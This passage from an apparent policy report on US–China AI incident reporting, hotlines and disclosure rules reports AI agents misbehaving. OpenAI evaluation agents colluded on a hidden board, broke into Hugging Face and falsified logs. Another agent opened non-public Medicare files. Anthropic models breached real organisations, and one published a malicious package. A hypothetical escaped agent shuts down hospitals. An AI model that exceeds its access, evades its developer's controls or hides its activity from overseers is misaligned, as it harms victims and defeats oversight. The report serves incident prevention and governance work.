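A plan has to settle whether near misses count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tracks news reports about AI, calls an event an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm is only plausible. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) shows that its monitor even classed news of possible US–China talks as a hazard, because the articles mentioned credible future crises. The hazard category works for a database but is far too broad for a legal duty. A national plan should limit near misses to cases where an AI system did something dangerous and a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

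Karson and Koh define an incident much more narrowly for the channel, as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. This definition suits an emergency line, but a national body should also collect reports of smaller events, since several minor break-ins by the same kind of agent may be the only warning of a major one.

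California's SB 53 is narrow too. Its "critical safety incidents" are of four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

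An agent that quietly breaks into a foreign government's website and hurts nobody would probably not qualify.

China's rules apply to much smaller losses. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set four severity levels and require reports from the second lowest up. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). The American state laws set the threshold for catastrophe at more than $1 billion. But the Chinese measures concern damage to networks and data, so they might not cover a model that deceives its developer or helps someone make a pathogen.

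The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent and unclear definitions as its first finding. The two countries could reduce this problem by using the same scale for AI incidents alongside their existing laws. The following scale is illustrative, and neither government has proposed it.

| Level | Example | First report to the national body | Notice to the other country |
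|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | A model tries to leave its test environment and a safeguard stops it | Monthly, in a batch | Totals only, twice a year |
| 2. Limited | An agent opens non-public files on someone else's system | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours of the report, if the system is in that country |
| 3. Serious | Agents break into a major platform, or an AI-driven attack closes a hospital | Within 24 hours | The same day, if the harm has crossed the border or could |
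| 4. Extreme | An AI system interferes with a power grid or a nuclear command network | Within one hour | At once, with a copy to the leaders' offices |

### Reporting deadlines

According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. The Chinese deadlines are far shorter and apply to different people.

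| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | In the text passed in 2025, when the developer learns of the incident or has facts that support a reasonable belief in one | State authorities |
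| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 hours for central government bodies, 4 hours for most others | When the operator discovers the incident | The sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure; the provincial internet regulator for most others |

New York amended its law after the governor signed it, so a drafter should use the final text for the definitions and for when the reporting period starts.

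A four-hour deadline is easier to meet because a Chinese operator that doesn't yet know the cause of an incident can report the basic facts and add the rest later. A joint standard could copy that approach. A short first notice lets help start sooner, and a company is less likely to delay it if it doesn't have to include a full explanation.

The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as the period's length. If the period starts when a company "determines" that an incident has occurred, the company can delay reporting indefinitely by continuing to investigate. Starting it when the company reasonably suspects an incident prevents this, but will also produce false alarms.

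### Hugging Face: nine days before anyone could report

On 11–13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the software that graded them worked. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites.

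Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them that day.

### Medicare: 84 days

The second case did less damage, but the affected country took much longer to learn of it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS News.

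The table below applies the deadlines to both cases as if each rule had covered them. It also assumes that OpenAI noticed the access immediately in the Medicare case, which makes the rules look as useful as possible.

| Deadline | Hugging Face, counted from 20 July | Medicare, counted from 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (China, most operators) | 20 July | 18 June |
| 24 hours (SB 53, danger to life) | 21 July | 19 June |
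| 72 hours (RAISE) | 23 July | 21 June |
| 15 days (SB 53, other incidents) | 4 August | 3 July |

No deadline would have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face attack before 20 July, because the company had not yet recognised the attackers as its own agents. By then the attack had been over for a week. A rule could have helped between 16 and 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. If a national body had received the technical details from Hugging Face, it could have asked every developer running cyber evaluations to check their logs for matches that day. For this to work, the rules would have to authorise the body to ask and require developers to answer, which a reporting deadline does not do.

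In the Medicare case, how much sooner a 72-hour rule would have brought the first report depends on how much of the 84 days OpenAI spent unaware of the access. If OpenAI noticed it immediately, the report would have come 81 days earlier. If OpenAI found it only in early September, while going back over old runs, the report would have come a few days earlier at most.

Either way, a report under SB 53 or RAISE would have gone to a state office in California or New York, and neither law requires anyone to tell a foreign government. The event probably would not have met SB 53's definition, since it involved no death or injury. The Hugging Face attack is more likely to meet it because of the falsified logs, but a lawyer could dispute whether the attack showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 also keeps these reports out of public records, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a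 developer has filed one.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which three of its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

The Future Society also lists late detection among its main findings, and these cases support that. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can make detection worse, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. A national plan therefore needs to require developers to look. They should store logs where their agents can't alter them, review those logs on a schedule, and run a contact point where a victim can ask at any hour whether an intruder is one of their agents.

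### The receiving body

The Cyberspace Administration already has a central role in China's cyber incident reporting. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. A Chinese framework could refer to both the reporting system and the plan, and explain which one applies when a model escapes its developer's control without damaging a network.

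The United States would have to name a federal body. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to develop AI-specific standards for incident response, and CAISI already knows the developers. But it is small, and companies can decline to give it information. A framework could designate CAISI as the single federal contact and request that California and New York forward reports, though the framework couldn't compel the states to do so.

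NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes three jobs. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Incident response deals with the harm. CAISI could take on the first two with more staff, but it has no power to shut anything down.

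Companies also need an incentive to disclose incidents, and The Future Society found that hard to design. A company that reports promptly gives regulators, journalists and litigants material to use against it. Treating a prompt report as a mitigating factor in any penalty would partly address this. Protecting employees who report what their employer has hidden would also help. CSIS found such protection in most of the rules it compared, but not in RAISE.

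### Containing the harm and telling those affected

For a model that runs on its developer's servers, containment means stopping the agents, revoking their access and preserving the evidence. The developer has to do most of this. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. An American plan should therefore specify who may ask a company to stop a model and state that the company can refuse.

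When copies of an open-weight model carry out an attack, the companies hosting those copies have to contain it, along with the organisations that need to repair their systems. The plan should name the agency that contacts these companies and organisations, because the model's developer may have no connection with them.

Victims need notice early enough to change passwords, check what the intruder copied and warn the people whose data it accessed. If the victim is abroad, the notice should go to the affected organisation and its government at the same time. Sending it only through diplomats would add days, and if only the organisation were told, its government might learn from the press that a foreign AI system had been inside the organisation's network.

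A public account of the incident should follow. OpenAI and METR published an account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. It showed outsiders how the agents had communicated, so other developers could check for the same behaviour in their own tests. SB 53 provides only for an anonymised annual summary by the state. China's measures require a report to the authorities within 30 days of the end of the response, but that report isn't public.

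The Future Society also found that response capacity "exists on paper only". A government can cheaply test its own capacity with an exercise in which officials receive a fictional incident report at night and have to find the developer, the victim and the right foreign contact.

The incident section of a framework might read as follows. Neither government has proposed this wording.

> Developers should report AI incidents to [Agency] within the time set for the incident's severity level, starting when they have reasonable grounds to suspect one. The first report need not identify the cause, but a fuller report should follow within 15 days. Developers should keep logs where their AI systems cannot alter them, review them at least monthly, and answer [Agency]'s questions about a suspected incident within 24 hours. [Agency] will notify known victims, and the government of any affected country,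 within 72 hours of a report, or sooner where the severity level requires it. [Agency] will publish an account of each serious or extreme incident within 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. [Agency] will run one exercise a year and publish its date.

### What the channel still lacks

The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist, but on little else. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, US officials had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, which would leave out most break-ins. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent was still describing a direct channel as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

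Investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). He asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as one.

### Who answers

Asia Society lists at least eight US bodies with a claim to part of the subject and concludes that none is clearly in charge of it. Bessent leads the talks, but his staff is small. The White House's cyber office has sought to lead on frontier models, though KJZZ reported that Trump replaced its director in November amid growing technology outages. The NSA has the expertise, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence organisation should take part in the first rounds of a dialogue with China.

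Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of a US–China line for AI incidents, with technical support from CAISI. The department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a permanent message link with Moscow, and they imagine an AI version with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. The Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration would lead, which would put technical staff closer to the line. They want civilians at both ends because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute. Godek and Elmgren, by contrast, would include military subgroups and adapt the existing defence lines for AI incidents in the physical world.

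State and CAISI look like the best American pair, since State has experience running a permanent link and CAISI can tell whether a message makes technical sense. Triolo also wants technical staff dedicated to the channel, and Asia Society's account of the 2024 talks supports this. Asia Society attributes the collapse of the 2024 channel after the change of US administration mainly to its staffing by generalist diplomats and White House officials, who had no institution behind them with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

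### What triggers a message

Brookings researcher Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage, whether physical or economic. His example is an AI system that attacks a hospital's network by accident and forces the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says communication should quickly reach both leaders if either kind of incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

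Triolo has a lower threshold in mind, and thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Tsinghua CISS suggests sorting the risks for the wider dialogue into misuse by non-state actors, malfunction and systemic risks. Those categories would help the two sides plan an agenda, but a duty officer couldn't use them to decide whether to call the other country.

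The 2026 cases show how much the choice matters. Suppose each had crossed the border between the United States and China.

| Suggested trigger | A case like Hugging Face | A case like Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Yes | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Only if the losses were large | Probably not |
| Sisson: accident during research, or deliberate attack | Yes, as an accident | Yes, if the agent was part of research |
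| Karson and Koh: danger that requires an urgent, large-scale response | Arguable | No |

Chan's threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies, but the officials at each end might go a year without a message and then receive their first one during a crisis. Karson and Koh want routine exchanges for this reason. The four-level scale allows both, with urgent notices for the upper levels and periodic totals for near misses.

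One event from spring 2026 fits none of these triggers well. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the US and China during US military operations against Iran. The incident involved no intruder and no victim abroad. Few governments would voluntarily report such a case, because they would have to tell a rival that their own intelligence had failed.

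### What a message contains

Karson and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and limit it to factual, technical information, excluding attribution, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. A voluntary channel fits the position of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote after the summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but how long it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

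| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| When the incident began and whether it is still going on | Who the sender thinks is to blame |
| Which systems and network addresses are involved | How the sender's intelligence services know |
| Whether an AI agent is acting without human direction, and how sure the sender is | The model's weights, prompts or exploit code |
| What the sender has done to stop it, and what it asks the recipient to do | Other disputes, such as chips or Taiwan |
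| When the next message will come | Promises about the cause before anyone has checked |

### The call China refused in 2023

On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the country. Kimmel writes that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said days later that it had refused the call because the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

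So the failure was political, and better equipment would not have prevented it. It also followed a pattern. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Setting up a call on the Defense Telephone Link also takes 48 hours' notice, and an AI agent could finish its attack in that time.

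Civilian staff might help, but China also suspended civilian climate talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Written messages are more promising because the recipient doesn't have to agree to a conversation. Beijing could have read a message from Austin without replying. Automatic receipts and daily test messages would make it easier to notice if the other country stopped responding, and harder for that country to explain its silence.

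A message from China to the United States would have been more useful in 2023. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. If it had sent that explanation on 28 January, when the balloon entered American airspace, Washington would have had a week to compare the claim with the balloon's flight path and equipment. Washington would probably still have concluded that it was a spy balloon, because delivering a doubtful explanation early through a channel doesn't make it convincing.

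### An attack that one side suspects the other of ordering

Karson and Koh would leave clearly adversarial attacks by states to other mechanisms, but in the first hours an accident and an attack may look the same. Experts from a US–China dialogue, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), say an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Their proposals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, red lines around nuclear systems, and human control over consequential cyberattacks. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other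 that no deliberate attack was under way.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and shuts down several hospitals in Shanghai. The traffic comes from servers in Virginia, so Beijing suspects the NSA and asks Washington for an explanation.

For a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. If Washington had asked American developers on the first day, all of them could honestly have said that they knew of nothing. If Washington had then denied American involvement to Beijing, it would have unknowingly given a false denial, and correcting it a week later would have looked like an admission of guilt.

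A safer first reply would separate two questions: "Did our government order this?" and "Did a system from our country do this?" A president can ask the military and intelligence chiefs the first question directly and get an answer fairly quickly. It would be easier to answer if both countries kept to the understanding Bessent described, according to Reuters, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, because someone would then have approved any large attack. The second question may take days to answer. Washington should answer the first and say when it will report back on the second.

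Beijing would have little reason to believe a denial from Washington, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. Beijing could give more weight to what Washington did, so its first message might list the addresses the traffic comes from and ask Washington to have them cut off, without accusing anyone. If the traffic stops within the hour, the hospitals can recover, whoever was responsible. Beijing would also have a reason to wait before retaliating, although this wouldn't prove Washington's innocence, because a guilty government could also call off its attack.

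States have used such lines for accusations too. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their nuclear risk centres to cyber crises, and on 31 October 2016 President Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, according to War on the Rocks. If the United States and China barred all messages about suspected state attacks from their channel, they could not use it in the cases where a misunderstanding could do the most damage. The better rule is to accept these messages but keep arguments over blame out of the channel.

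The official on duty is also unlikely to know about a secret operation by another part of the same government. For incidents that involve nuclear command or a power grid, the channel must therefore reach someone who can find out. Sisson's rule that such cases go quickly to the two leaders would do that, if both take the call.

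## Disclosing information about high-risk uses

People use "high-risk AI" to mean two different things. It can mean any AI used in a sensitive setting, such as a hospital, a bank's lending desk, a power grid or a police station, however simple the software. It can also mean a model with dangerous abilities, such as breaking into company networks, even when someone is using it for a harmless task like formatting a spreadsheet. A basic program that ranks patients by urgency is high-risk only in the first sense.

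The two meanings lead to different disclosures by different people. When a system is used in a sensitive setting such as a hospital, the operator knows what the system decides, how often it is wrong and who can overrule it, while the developer usually can't report how patients fared. When the model itself is dangerous, for example because of its skill with pathogens, a hospital can't report on that skill, but the developer knows what testers found and which safeguards are on.

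American rules use both meanings. The federal government applies the first to its own agencies, while California and New York apply the second in their laws on frontier developers. As CSIS notes, those state laws put duties only on developers, so a hospital or utility that uses a covered model has none under them. China's registers mostly use neither meaning. They cover services that could sway public opinion, which includes a popular chatbot but not software in a control room.

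A joint text that promised "transparency for high-risk uses" without defining them would let each government cite its existing rules as compliance. A definition limited to sensitive settings would leave out the dangerous models that led the two governments to negotiate, and one limited to those models would leave out most of the people affected by AI decisions. The text could cover both with one extra sentence, as long as it gave operators and developers separate duties.

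### Who needs to know what

| Recipient | What it needs | What others can reasonably keep from it |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | That AI took part, and how to reach someone who can change the outcome | How the model works |
| The public | Purpose, supplier, error rates, known limits, human oversight | Locations, unrepaired flaws, personal data |
| The regulator | Full test reports, the exact model version, what the system can control | Very little |
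| The other government | Everything public, plus warnings about flaws in models that its own operators use | Where the sender's own systems use those models |

Disclosure rules most easily overlook the people affected by a decision. In France, a 2016 law requires the government to tell people when it has automated a decision about them, lets them appeal to a human reviewer, and opens the algorithms to public records requests. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* calls this arguably the international gold standard. Neither the US nor China requires as much of its own agencies.

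### What US agencies publish

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the rules for civilian agencies. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that a use is high-impact if it serves any of a long list of purposes, including patient diagnosis, safety functions of critical infrastructure, identification of criminal suspects and decisions on public benefits.

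An agency with a high-impact use of AI must follow seven practices or stop using the system. It must test before deployment, assess the impact, monitor results, train operators, keep a human in charge, offer appeals and take feedback. None of these requires the agency to tell a person that AI played a part in a decision, and people are unlikely to appeal against the use of AI if they don't know about it.

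Each agency also publishes a yearly inventory as a spreadsheet on its website. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the fields. For most uses, the inventory includes the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, whether a vendor supplied it and what data went into it. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies also answer nine questions about risk, most of them multiple choice. They report whether they tested the system before deployment, but the inventory has no field for the test results.

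The rules on withholding are better. An agency may remove only the details that the law protects and must publish the rest of the entry. OMB expressly forbids withholding information to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. A joint text could copy that rule almost word for word.

Agencies have not followed the instructions closely. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. That share has probably fallen since. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the seven practices. Around then, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal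 agencies. Not all were ready*. The department also moved four uses back to development or retired them, which freed them from the requirements. NASA reported that its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review.

The "principal basis" test causes a deeper problem because an agency can escape it by saying that a person makes the final decision. OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but agencies still ruled out 110 uses that OMB's list presumed to be high-impact. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings said that many of them cited this test, which she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine.

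The test for high-impact AI leaves a lot of room for interpretation in hiring. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact.

### What US developers publish

Besides its safety framework, a large frontier developer covered by SB 53 has to publish a report on each new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It also sends summaries of the risks from models it uses internally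 to the state, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

Outsiders can check whether a developer reported on a particular danger and compare the report with the company's promises, but they can't tell which hospitals, banks or police forces use the model.

The best recent evidence on company disclosure is discouraging, though it predates these duties. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100. The average was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the drop may come from changes in the questions and the companies covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release and with what effects. SB 53, which came into force the following month, does little to make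 companies disclose this information about use and effects, which matters most for sensitive settings.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not how good its safety work is. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the same point about the state laws, under which a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for the frameworks, list them in a public catalogue and check whether companies follow them. This would require an act of Congress.

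### What China registers and labels

China's older register covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video or rank search results. Since March 2022, companies providing these algorithms have also had to explain the basic logic to users and let them turn off personalised recommendations, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used the register's user manual to work out what companies submit. Officials receive information on training data and a security self-assessment, while the public gets a much shorter description.

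Generative AI services go on a separate list. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and local regulators had registered another 435 applications built on filed models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's next entry lists another 72 and 49 for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 applications.

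For each service, the published list gives little more than the model's name, the company, the place, a filing number and a date. The filing itself contains far more, because the provider has to show that it meets the safety standard. Outsiders can therefore learn that a model passed, but not what it scored or what it got wrong. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* asks whether the filing process is a register or a licence that lets the government control which models go online. Providers have to complete it before launch, so it works much like a licence.

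Labels reach more people. Since September 2025, Chinese providers have had to put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and a hidden mark in the file's data that identifies the provider. Platforms check for the hidden mark and warn users. Regulators took action in February 2026 against false content without labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). But labels only show where content came from, so they can't disclose the use of AI to turn down a loan or move a patient down a queue, which produces no content to label.

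China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover companion chatbots. The December 2025 draft required providers to tell users that they were talking to a machine and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The final duties may differ, so negotiators should check the final text. Unlike OMB's rules, the Chinese rules require providers to inform users while they are using the service.

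| Source | Who files | What anyone can read | What officials or companies keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Civilian agencies | Purpose, outputs, mostly yes-or-no answers on risk | Impact assessments, test results |
| SB 53 reports | Large frontier developers | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports |
| China's algorithm register | Providers whose algorithms could sway opinion | A short description of the algorithm | Training data, self-assessment |
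| China's generative AI list | Providers of services to the public | Model, company, filing number, date | Test results |
| China's content labels | Providers and platforms | A mark on the content | Records of users who asked for unmarked files |

### A clause that covers both meanings

The wording below is another illustration, with no official backing on either side.

> Each framework will cover (a) AI systems that contribute to decisions or actions that could seriously affect a person's health, liberty, livelihood or essential services, and (b) frontier models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For (a), operators should tell affected people that AI was involved and how to reach someone who can change the outcome. They should also publish the system's purpose, supplier, known limits, human oversight, and error rates for the main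 groups it affects. For (b), developers should publish a report on each model by its release date. Operators and developers should file fuller details with [Agency]. Anyone who withholds information should state what kind it is and why. Each government will publish the number of uses it exempts for security reasons and name the body that reviews them.

The wording "contribute to" follows Friedler's suggestion and includes systems that "principal basis" excludes. Agencies and companies will complain that it covers too much. The words "could seriously affect" limit its scope, but officials would still have to report many systems they now leave out.

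### A triage system in a public hospital

Suppose a Veterans Affairs hospital in Ohio and a public hospital in Shanghai buy the same software, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. The software isn't a frontier model, so part (b) doesn't apply and the developer doesn't have to report on dangerous capabilities.

In Ohio, OMB presumes that the use is high-impact because the software assesses patients' risk. The public can read an inventory entry that gives the software's purpose and a "yes" beside pre-deployment testing. A nearby county hospital could run the same software without an entry because OMB's rules cover only federal agencies. The hospital in Shanghai would probably appear on neither register because only its staff use the software. However, China's Personal Information Protection Law gives patients the right to ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major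 effect on them, and to refuse such a decision if it is made by automation alone. Having a nurse approve each ranking would probably remove the right to refuse, so the Chinese law has much the same weakness as OMB's "principal basis" test.

The error rates would be the most useful addition. Software that misses 3 percent of urgent cases overall could miss 2 percent among men and 6 percent among women if three quarters of the patients are men, as is plausible in a veterans' hospital. Neither a "yes" nor the overall figure would reveal the difference. Nurses who knew both rates could double-check the women whom the software ranks low.

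The notice to patients has to suit an emergency ward. Hospitals could post a sign explaining that software helps set the order in which patients are seen, and that any patient can ask a nurse to reassess them. This would be more useful than a letter about appeals, which is no help to someone with chest pain if it arrives three weeks later.

### A grid operator with a model from the other country

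Suppose a private American utility downloads Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, and runs it on its own servers to advise the control room on which power lines to switch. Both parts of the clause apply, because the setting is sensitive and testers have found that Kimi K3 can attack weakly defended networks. A Chinese operator could likewise use an American open-weight model to advise its control room.

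Existing AI disclosure rules barely cover this case. OMB's inventory doesn't include private utilities. China's list shows which services have completed their filing in China, but not who downloaded the weights abroad. Moonshot, the developer, doesn't know about the use, so it can't report it or warn the utility if someone finds a hidden flaw.

The operator has to disclose how it uses the model, mostly in confidence. It should tell the energy regulator which exact version it runs, where it got the file, which equipment the model can control, whether staff approve each action, and how the control room would run without the model. If researchers then found a flaw in the model, the regulator could call every affected operator the same day.

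Publishing the same details would help attackers choose a target. It would also penalize utilities that report honestly. Treasury Secretary Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous", The Straits Times reported, and few utilities would want to be publicly listed as customers. A yearly count of grid operators that use AI in control rooms, with the share that require human approval, would give the public some basis for judging these uses without identifying individual facilities.

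The other government should be told about the flaw, but it should not get the operator's filing either, since the filing would show which systems depend on the AI. Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, told China Daily that he wants the two governments to share information on malicious uses of AI, including threats to hospitals and power grids (Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Here, Washington would tell Beijing that a particular version of a model can be made to ignore its operator, without saying which American utility runs it. Washington might hesitate if its own hackers could use the flaw, and a disclosure clause is unlikely to change that.

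### Police and intelligence

Both governments would exempt intelligence work, and a clause that pretended otherwise would not survive the first meeting. Policing is less clear-cut.

American federal police do disclose some uses of AI. Brookings found that 170 of the Justice Department's entries, just over half of its inventory, are for law enforcement. Some entries contain very little detail, such as one that lists an FBI tool's output only as "text", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026). Agencies also downgraded 32 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, including nine Justice Department tools for law enforcement. The inventories don't cover city and state police, intelligence agencies, or any AI that forms part of a national security system, and the Pentagon doesn't have to file one.

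China's registers cover only services offered to the public, so they leave out police systems. Chinese privacy law binds state bodies in principle, but they do not have to notify people when doing so would impede their duties.

If both sides exempt the same field, they can still disclose the size of the exemption. OMB already requires an agency that waives a safety practice for a secret use to publish how many such uses it has and how many practices it waived for each. Applied more widely, this rule would give a yearly count of exempt uses by broad purpose, such as "identifying people from images", and the name of whoever reviews them.

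Critics will rightly answer that a count is poor scrutiny, because it can't show whether a face-matching system picks out the wrong people. In the United States, inspectors general, congressional committees and sometimes courts can investigate the uses being counted. China has no independent body that publishes comparable findings on its security services, so the same clause would produce less scrutiny there. Realistically, the count would show how widely the exemption is used. If it doubled in a year, or if ordinary policing began to be counted as "security", journalists and legislators could ask why. The leaders' unwritten understanding on human control of military AI covers neither police work nor disclosure.

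### Public, confidential, or both

Disclosures about sensitive settings mostly would not expose trade secrets, because an error rate describes a product's results rather than how it was made. Companies will still raise trade secrets as their first objection, which has more force for training data and test methods. Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, reports that OMB already requires federal agencies buying large language models to collect summary documents on the system and its data, while cautioning them against demanding sensitive technical details.

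The fear that disclosure will help attackers is more serious, and the usual response is to have developers file information confidentially. ARI's plan combines public and confidential disclosure. Developers would publish their frameworks, and would publish test results when they release a model. They would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days. The government would publish a yearly industry-wide summary.

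This has two weaknesses. A summary covering only five or six companies will be either too vague to be informative or detailed enough for rivals to guess which company is which. And a confidential report protects the public only if someone competent reads it, which would be hard for a body as small as CAISI to ensure. Governments can also be secretive. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't tell what requirements they have to meet, and the public can't tell whether safety is the reason. A government that requires disclosure should publish its own criteria for blocking releases, at least in outline.

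The last objection is that disclosure turns into paperwork. The empty fields and one-word answers in the American inventories give this objection plenty of support. Even complete forms can become less informative over time. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025, which left her with "a lot less confidence" in the people running the systems.

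The remedy is a shorter form with harder questions. For example, an agency can answer "What share of urgent cases did the system miss?" with one number, but only if it has run the test. The regulator should publish the form with any unanswered questions left blank, and name the operator unless security forbids it. An operator that leaves a question blank past a deadline should have to suspend the system. The April deadline suggests that this can work on a small scale, since the Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or dropped every use that fell short. But it also shows that agencies can avoid the requirements, because several just removed the high-impact label.

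## Revising the frameworks and checking that they are followed

Suppose each government had published a framework in January 2026 and promised the next edition for January 2028. Within nine months, events would have overtaken the text:

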